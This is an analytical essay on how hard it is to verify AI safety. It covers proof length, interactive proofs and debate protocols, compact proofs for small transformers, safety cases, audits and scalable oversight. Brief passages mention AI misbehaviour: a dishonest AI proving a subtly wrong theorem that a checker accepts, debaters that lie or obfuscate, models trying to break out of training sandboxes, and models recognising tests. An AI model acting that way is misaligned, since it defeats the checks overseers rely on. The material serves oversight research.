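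If NP ≠ coNP, some safe policies need proofs longer than any polynomial, but those proofs could still be much shorter than exponential. A fast verifier also limits proof length, because the record of its run is a proof once somebody has shown that the verifier works. So if the October algorithms for 3-SAT are correct, every formula without a solution has a proof whose length grows no faster than the algorithms' running time.

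For some proof systems, it has been proved without any assumptions that certain proofs must be exponentially long. One such system is *resolution*, whose only rule is to conclude "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. A standard 3-SAT solver in effect produces a resolution proof as it runs, so it takes exponential time on the pigeon formulas however well it chooses its steps. But a proof system that can add inequalities has short proofs for the same formulas, because it can count pigeons and holes. For the ordinary textbook rules of propositional logic, nobody has proved even a superpolynomial lower bound on proof length.

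### Choosing a policy that has a short proof

These limits apply to the hardest safe policies of each size, but a builder needs only one policy that performs the task. Someone who multiplies two 300-digit primes knows the factors of the product, even if nobody else can find them. Similarly, a builder can start with a safety argument and design the policy around it.

Supplying the proof is easy for some specifications. Suppose a huge network controls a valve that must stay shut when fewer than 100 sensors report yes. The builder can add a filter that counts the yes reports and keeps the valve shut if there are fewer than 100, whatever the network outputs. The proof then has to cover only the filter, so its length doesn't depend on the network's number of parameters N, and the specification holds even if the network itself is impossible to verify.

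A filter works only if a program can recognise a forbidden action before it happens. The specification "Never give advice that helps someone build a weapon" doesn't include such a program. To prove compliance with specifications like this, the builder would need an argument about the network itself, and ordinary training doesn't provide one. Training adjusts millions of weights until the outputs look right, and afterwards the builder may know little more than the overseer about why the network behaves as it does.

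### Code that carries its own proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1996 as a way to run programs from untrusted sources safely. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that an operating system runs on incoming network traffic. The operating system publishes its safety rules, such as which parts of memory the program may read. The program's author sends the program with a proof that it follows those rules. A small checker examines the proof once, and the program can then run at full speed without further checks. If somebody tampers with the program, either the check fails or the altered program still follows the rules.

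In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed something similar for advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate others can check. The certificate covers the AI system's effects on its surroundings, a far more ambitious goal than proving that a program follows a rule about memory.

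The main objection is that a proof covers only the dangers included in the world model. A proof that a laboratory robot never makes a dangerous pathogen would need a model of which DNA sequences are dangerous, and biologists can't write one. Supporters reply that the model can allow for a range of possibilities where the facts are uncertain, and that a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system when observations fall outside that range. This reply is convincing for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already use such models, but much less so for an AI system that talks to millions of people. A model broad enough to include everything those people might do would probably be too vague to support a useful proof.

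### Whether some safe behaviour has no proof at all

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a different argument for attaching proofs. Its starting point is that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, however long it runs.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. Hasan uses x to encode the input, the output and the applicable rules for a single decision. P(x) means that the output follows the rules. The verifier is a formal theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. Every statement provable in T is true, and a program can list T's proofs one by one.

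The theorem is that, once n is large enough, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Suppose T could prove one for n = 1,000,000. A program could then list T's proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the x in that statement. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe T and roughly 20 more to write down n. Unless T takes about a million bits to describe, this short program prints a string that supposedly no program of up to a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

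This argument doesn't involve running time, so the theorem doesn't show whether the cost of verification grows exponentially. It also doesn't show that safe decisions lack proofs. T can't prove K(x) > n, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974, but a verifier only needs a proof of P(x). Suppose a car must brake when any sensor reports an object within ten metres. A decision based on a million random readings has very high complexity, but a program can compare each reading with ten, and the record of those comparisons proves P(x). The same is true of any rule that a program can always evaluate. For such rules, the theorem therefore doesn't imply Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity.

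Hasan concludes that each decision should come with its own proof. But an attached proof also has to be valid in some theory, so if T has no proof of P(x), nobody can attach one that a checker for T would accept. The better argument for attaching proofs is that checking a proof usually takes less time than finding it.

### Proof length measured on small transformers

Whether trained networks have short proofs is partly an empirical question. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much shorter a proof can be when its writer understands the network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to test in full, and the models were right on an average of 99.92% of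 them.

The researchers then worked out how the models did it. Each model pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
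| "Cubic" | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without one of its tricks | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on a theorem that if a transformer of this kind is right on certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full list. The sub-cubic proofs need less computation because they bound parts of the model separately. This loses accuracy, because the bounds on two parts that depend on the same number may use different worst-case values for it. The trick in the last row reduces the loss by moving most of the shared dependence into one part.

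For this task, understanding the network also changes how proof length grows with the length of the input, from exponentially to polynomially. If the list doubles from four numbers to eight, trying every input takes about 34 million times as much computation, while the cubic proof takes four times as much.

The guarantees cover average accuracy, so they don't rule out every failure. A guaranteed minimum of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, whereas the models typically made about 13,000. If a 5% risk of error is acceptable, 60 random tests without a failure support nearly the same conclusion with far less work, though without the certainty of a proof.

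Gross and colleagues found that small approximation errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. When nobody knows how the errors in different parts of a network interact, whoever writes the proof has to assume the worst possible combination. In one case, this made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

Later work has used proof length to grade explanations. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing whether an explanation is accurate and simple. But researchers still had to write each proof by hand.

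*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A *crosscoder* is a tool that rewrites a network's internal numbers, at many layers at once, as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows these features from layer to layer and keeps an upper limit on the accumulated error. Each layer can multiply the existing error by some factor, and it also adds new error. If the factor is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error a single layer adds.

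Much of the new error arises because features interact. ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but handling 3 and −2 separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Training the crosscoder so that one feature dominates each neuron raised that feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but also raised the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. So far, short proofs about entire trained networks exist only for toy tasks.

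### Proofs written by AI

AI can reduce the work of finding proofs. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some of them. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. By October 2026, AI had moved from competition problems to research results, and the 3-SAT algorithms that AI models had found also came with Lean proofs. Published proofs don't include the computing time or failed attempts behind them, so these examples don't give a price per proof.

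An overseer can accept such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because Lean's checker applies the same rules to every proof. But somebody still has to read the theorem's statement to check that it matches the specification. A dishonest or careless AI could prove that the valve stays shut in normal weather when the specification requires it to stay shut in all weather, and the checker would accept the proof.

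Faster search also can't shorten the shortest proof. If every proof of a network's safety has at least 2^300 lines, no AI can write one down. AI may therefore help most with the choice of policy, by writing ordinary programs and their proofs together. Unlike trained networks, programs have modules and comments that make proofs easier.

### Questioning the prover

If the overseer can ask questions, it can check claims that probably have no short written proof. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier chooses its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a dishonest one almost never does.

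The main technique is the *sum-check protocol*, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains round by round. The protocol begins by turning a policy into a polynomial. For example, a controller might open a valve only when both of its sensors read yes. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the polynomial is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Adding its values over all four combinations of sensor readings gives the number of combinations that open the valve. The true count is 1, but suppose a dishonest prover claims it is 0. The prover and verifier both do their arithmetic using only remainders after division by 101.

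1. The verifier asks for the sum with x₁ left as a variable. The true answer is g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) = x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false answer, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and substitutes it for x₁. The prover must now defend the claim that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 0. The true value is 37.
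3. The verifier asks for g(37, x₂). The true answer is 37x₂, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, so the prover again sends the constant 0.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 58, and calculates g(37, 58) itself. 37 × 58 is 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25. The prover's answer implies 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

A false answer goes undetected only if the verifier picks a number at which it agrees with the true one. The answers here must be straight lines, and two different lines agree in at most one place, so the chance is about 1% in each round and 2% overall. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) states that, in general, the chance is at most n · d/p for a polynomial of degree d in n variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime p.

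For a controller built from a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, the polynomial's degree is at most 3,000. The verifier uses a prime larger than 2^300, so that a nonzero count can't leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it. The verifier then accepts a false claim with probability below 10^−84. It asks 300 questions and evaluates the polynomial once, instead of trying all 2^300 inputs.

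Adi Shamir extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The result covers questions such as whether a plan with loops succeeds with a given probability.

Interaction lets the overseer avoid the exponential computation, but the builder still has to do it. To answer the first question about the controller with 300 sensors, an honest prover that knows no shortcut has to add up 2^300 values.

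For ordinary computations, the work of proving and checking is manageable. In a *doubly efficient* interactive proof, the honest prover takes only polynomially longer than the computation, and the verifier takes far less time than repeating it would. A builder who spends months running branch and bound could use such a proof to convince an overseer of the result. Cryptographic versions compress the exchange into one short message, but they protect only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that such systems are already widely used in practice.

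### Debate between AI systems

The sum-check protocol needs a formula. In the last step, the verifier evaluated the controller on sensor readings of 37 and 58, which no real sensor reports. A polynomial accepts such inputs, but much of what people want from AI depends on human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is fair, but can't judge a clause whose yes/no features are 37 and 58. When a computation can consult a black box such as the lawyer, IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general.

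*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps. It gives the computation's state halfway through, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 20 rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. A computation with 2^300 steps takes 300 rounds, if each intermediate state is short enough to write down. With optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE, and this remains true when some steps depend on human judgement.

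*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate and the input, or 23 bits for a million gates. Proving that the judge sometimes needs slightly more would be hard, because a lower bound of log₂ n + 6 bits for a problem in NP with n-bit inputs would show that the problem needs at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for this type of circuit is about 5n.

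These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To defend the truth about a computation of 2^300 steps, the honest debater must know its state after 2^299 steps. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post, ranks oversight methods by the problems they can solve under optimal play. One commenter objected that no physical machine could play such strategies, so arguments about optimal play don't establish the safety of real systems. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a method would achieve at its best. That is a reasonable basis for choosing which methods to study, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any trained system.

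*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In the paper's simplest protocol, the first debater writes out all T steps of its reasoning, the second identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

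The protocol assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument, and that the debaters can predict what people would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities. The protocol also defines the right answer by human judgement, so it can't correct a mistake that most people would make.

People often disagree, so a second version treats each judgement as a probability. For example, an AI system reviewing research on caffeine and learning might exclude a study because it expects three quarters of people to find a serious flaw in it. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The number of answers needed is proportional to K², where K measures how strongly the conclusion depends on small shifts in those probabilities. This number is constant for a given K, but it can be large. With K = 1, the published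 protocol requires about 20 million answers about one step, though a more careful proof could probably reduce that.

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, but leaving steps out creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a number is the product of two large secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, so at least one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and so loses the debate.

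*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's role. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into q smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only estimates the probability that each is true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If her argument has a flaw that neither of them can find, Alice can't do this, and Bob wins. Human judgement is used only in the last round. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an early version.

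Bob's computation can be much larger than Alice's. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), so each claim can have only a few parts. The protocol also rewards an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the whole. The paper measures stability with ρ, which is about 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. To guarantee correct answers, Bob's computation must grow with ρ^(2(d+1)), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this factor is about 2 × 10^13.

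A claim that a policy is safe in all q cases is much less stable, because a single false part makes the whole claim false. Here ρ equals q. The bound on Bob's computation is then larger than the number of steps in the whole argument, which is at most about q^d, so the protocol may save human effort but has not been proven to save computation.

Chen and colleagues run into a similar limit when they try to use only one prover. Their protocols work with human judgement if changing a small share ε of the individual judgements doesn't change the final answer. The most efficient one needs a number of human checks proportional to 1/ε, however many judgements the computation uses. This works for a conclusion based on a large majority of studies, but not for a contract that a single bad clause can ruin, because spot checks will probably miss the clause. Earlier work by other researchers shows that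 no single-prover protocol can handle all such cases efficiently. The claim that the policy never takes an unsafe action is one of these cases whenever people have to judge which actions are unsafe.

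## What each growth rate would mean for oversight

An overseer has limited computing power for checking policies. If the computing power needed for a check grows exponentially with policy size, checking larger policies will almost certainly take more than the overseer has. This can also happen at slower growth rates if policies get larger quickly enough.

### How far a growing budget goes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Suppose the budget for checking also grows fivefold a year, which may be generous.

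If a verifier that tries all 2^n inputs can try five times as many each year, it can handle about 2.3 (log₂ 5) more input bits each year. If it can check a valve controller with 50 binary sensors today, it can check one with 73 in ten years. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, each extra input symbol adds 15.6 bits, so the verifier can handle one more symbol about every 6.7 years.

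The same budget covers much larger policies if the number of steps needed is a low power of the number of parameters N. In the table, today's budget is just enough to check a policy with 1,000 parameters, which takes 2^50 steps in the last two rows.

| Cost proportional to | Largest checkable N after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| N | 5,000 | 9.8 billion |
| N^2 | 2,236 | 3.1 million |
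| N^3 | 1,710 | 214,000 |
| N^10 | 1,175 | 5,000 |
| 2^(1.58√N) | 1,095 | 2,144 |
| 2^(N/20) | 1,046 | 1,464 |

Whether this is enough depends on how fast policies grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers make the best use of a larger training budget by increasing parameters and training data in equal proportion, so fivefold annual growth in training compute multiplies N by √5, or about 2.24, each year. If the cost of verification grows with N^2, it also rises fivefold a year, as fast as the overseer's budget. If it grows with N^3, it rises about 11-fold a year, and an overseer whose budget just covers the cost today will need 3,125 times the budget it has after ten years.

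In the cubic case, a one-year pause in building larger models would make up for two years of the budget falling behind. In the exponential case, a single year of growth from 1,000 to 2,236 parameters raises the number of verification steps from 2^50 to about 2^112, and the budget would take almost 26 more years to catch up.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system already adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The system inspects every symbol a model produces and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. If the computing power for monitoring grows in proportion to the computing power for running the model, monitoring still adds 20% for larger models. If the first grew with N^2 and the second with N, monitoring a model ten times larger would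 add 200%. Monitoring covers only what a model does in use, so it doesn't establish how the model would behave on other inputs.

Random testing faces a similar race. Showing that a policy fails on less than a share ε of inputs takes about 3/ε runs, and each run takes time proportional to N. With the budget growing fivefold and N growing by 2.24, the overseer can afford 2.24 times as many runs each year, so the tolerance it can confirm shrinks by that factor. On an F-N curve with α = 1, this keeps up with society's demands only if the number of people an accident could kill grows no faster than 2.24-fold a year. (This assumes that the chance of an accident is proportional to the failure rate.)

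### What a proof of exponential growth would rule out

If someone proved, without any assumptions, that exact white-box verification of neural networks takes exponential time in N, an overseer could rule out finding one program that gives the right answer on every network in a reasonable time. The overseer could still approve networks from a restricted class that is easy to check, allow a small failure rate, or require the builder to supply a proof.

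An overseer could also use a verifier that sometimes rejects safe policies. Agarwal's trilemma lists what an overseer might give up. According to Agarwal, common training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback give up soundness, because they offer no guarantee over all inputs. For an aircraft controller, it is usually better to give up completeness, because refusing a safe policy means the developer must redesign it, while approving an unsafe one may kill people. This works only if the overseer has the authority to refuse, since an adviser whom the developer can ignore gains little from a sound verifier that keeps returning "not proved".

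Like the bound based on ETH, the proof would not show that any particular network is hard to check, or at what size checking becomes impractical.

An exact verifier that runs in polynomial time might still be too slow to use. If it took N^3 steps for a policy with N parameters, a trillion-parameter policy would need 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take about 32 billion years. With N^2 steps, the same computer would finish in under 12 days. The difference between N^2 and N^3 can therefore matter more to an overseer than the difference between polynomial and exponential growth.

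### Yao's three options

Yao concludes that the difficulty of verification leaves developers with three options. They can limit AI systems' capability to a level where verification is still feasible. They can accept what Yao calls "blind risk", relying on tests and monitoring instead of guarantees. Or they can look for new approaches that make systems safe by construction, without checking their behaviour against a predefined specification.

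The theorem behind this choice states that for any finite verification budget, there is some level of capability beyond which the required safety is impossible to achieve or verify. Even without the gaps in Yao's proof, this would be a weak conclusion, because a fixed budget eventually runs out at any growth rate, including a linear one. If the cost is proportional to N, a budget just enough to check a billion parameters won't cover two billion. The theorem doesn't establish whether the budget can grow as fast as the cost, which is what matters for oversight.

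The three options also leave out some of the most practical choices. A developer can limit what a system can affect without limiting what it can compute. For example, a filter on the valve controller's output limits what the controller can do, however capable the network behind it is. A developer can also verify one important property exactly and test the rest. An overseer can also make everyone wait, which helps if the work needed for verification grows polynomially and the resources available for it keep increasing.

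Yao's third option, building a system that is safe by construction, overlaps with the first because somebody still has to verify that the construction works. The designers have simply chosen a policy that is easy to verify. The second option, accepting unproven safety, covers a very wide range. It includes both a company that releases a model untested and one that first runs 3 billion independent tests, although the second company has evidence of how its model behaves.

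OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a version of the first option, in which shared industry standards would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. To measure capability, OpenAI favours combining *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. It suggests basing the first limit on how well people can monitor a model.

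This option would cap capability at the point where monitoring fails, while Yao's would cap it where exact verification becomes infeasible. Yao's limit would be much stricter, because exact verification of today's largest models is already far from feasible for almost any interesting specification. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how much computation verification takes, since two networks can predict text equally well but differ greatly in size. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

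Developers of the most capable models have mostly taken the second option, and some are uneasy about it. In September 2026, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

### Safety cases

The main alternative to a proof is a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a proof about one component, but it can also rely on test results, monitoring and limits on how people use the system.

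OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

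The standard of evidence is whether the argument persuades its reviewers. Several senior managers would examine each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These rules make approval harder to get, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

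The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several recommended practical safeguards, including tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training must stop. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of random testing. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

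OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. As one source of evidence, teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments used for training and reach the internet. If they fail, OpenAI has good reason to be more confident in the isolation, but a failed search doesn't measure the chance that a better attacker would succeed.

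The work needed for a safety case has no fixed relationship to N or n. A developer could write a 50-page argument for a model with a billion parameters and another of the same length for a model with a trillion. Safety cases therefore remain feasible when exact verification doesn't, but they may leave more unexamined as the model grows, and reviewers have to judge whether the gaps matter.

### Audits

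Some overseers are outsiders with legal authority. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

From 2028, the Act applies this requirement to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and responds to incidents. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result.

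The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements, using "generally accepted auditing standards". The Act sets no maximum failure rate for the model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running 3,000 random tests for a dangerous behaviour before each release. The auditor would check that the developer ran them and acted on the results. If the model passed them all, the tests would support a failure rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence. The developer could pass the audit with these tests even if people used the model a billion times a day.

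An audit like this takes more work when a company has more procedures, but adding parameters to its model makes little difference. The audit can catch a developer that skips its own tests or hides their results, which no neural network verifier would detect. However, a developer that follows a weak framework can still pass.

Faster verification alone wouldn't let auditors certify that a model is free of the catastrophic risks the Act covers. The Act defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier would need a mathematical rule for deciding which outputs contribute to such an incident. The Act doesn't provide one, though a court can interpret its words after an incident.

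### When people have to check more work

People still do much of the checking, and their time grows more slowly than computing power. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what happened at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output. Output was measured by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

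The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

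The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
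| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares and the 3.1-fold rise in volume suggest that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Apparently the reviewers had little spare time for careful reading, and most of the extra pull requests went to automated tools or received quick approvals.

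The company fell behind without any exponential growth. If every pull request needs one review, the work grows linearly with the number of pull requests, but the company's output grew twice as fast as its pool of reviewers.

The effect on quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure misses hidden flaws, which would worry an overseer of powerful AI most. The company also provided AI tools without spending limits, which makes it an unusually favourable place for AI-assisted programming.

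These figures measure how much checking people did, which can differ from verification cost in the formal sense, the amount of checking needed to reach a correct answer. A quick approval, for example, takes the same few seconds whether the code is right or wrong. The reviewers also had no precise specification, and they didn't establish that a change was correct on every input.

### When the overseer is weaker

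In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark examined a different limit: how often an AI system can successfully oversee a more capable one. They model oversight as a game between the two systems and give each an Elo rating, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time.

A system's rating as an overseer can differ from its general capability. In the model, the overseer rating rises in a straight line with general capability, between a floor for systems too weak to play the game and a ceiling for those that have mastered it. The researchers fitted such curves for four games, including a debate and a game in which the overseer looks for a flaw planted in a program.

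They also considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall success rate drops to 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

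For a general capability gap of 400 points, the researchers estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the planted-flaw game and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimated rates were lower for larger gaps.

These measurements show who wins, but not the size of a policy or the number of steps needed to check it. Even when the capability gap is wide, checking can take very little compute, as when a simple program checks a Lean proof written by AI. In a debate or a search for planted flaws, the overseer has no such proof and has to rely much more on its own ability.
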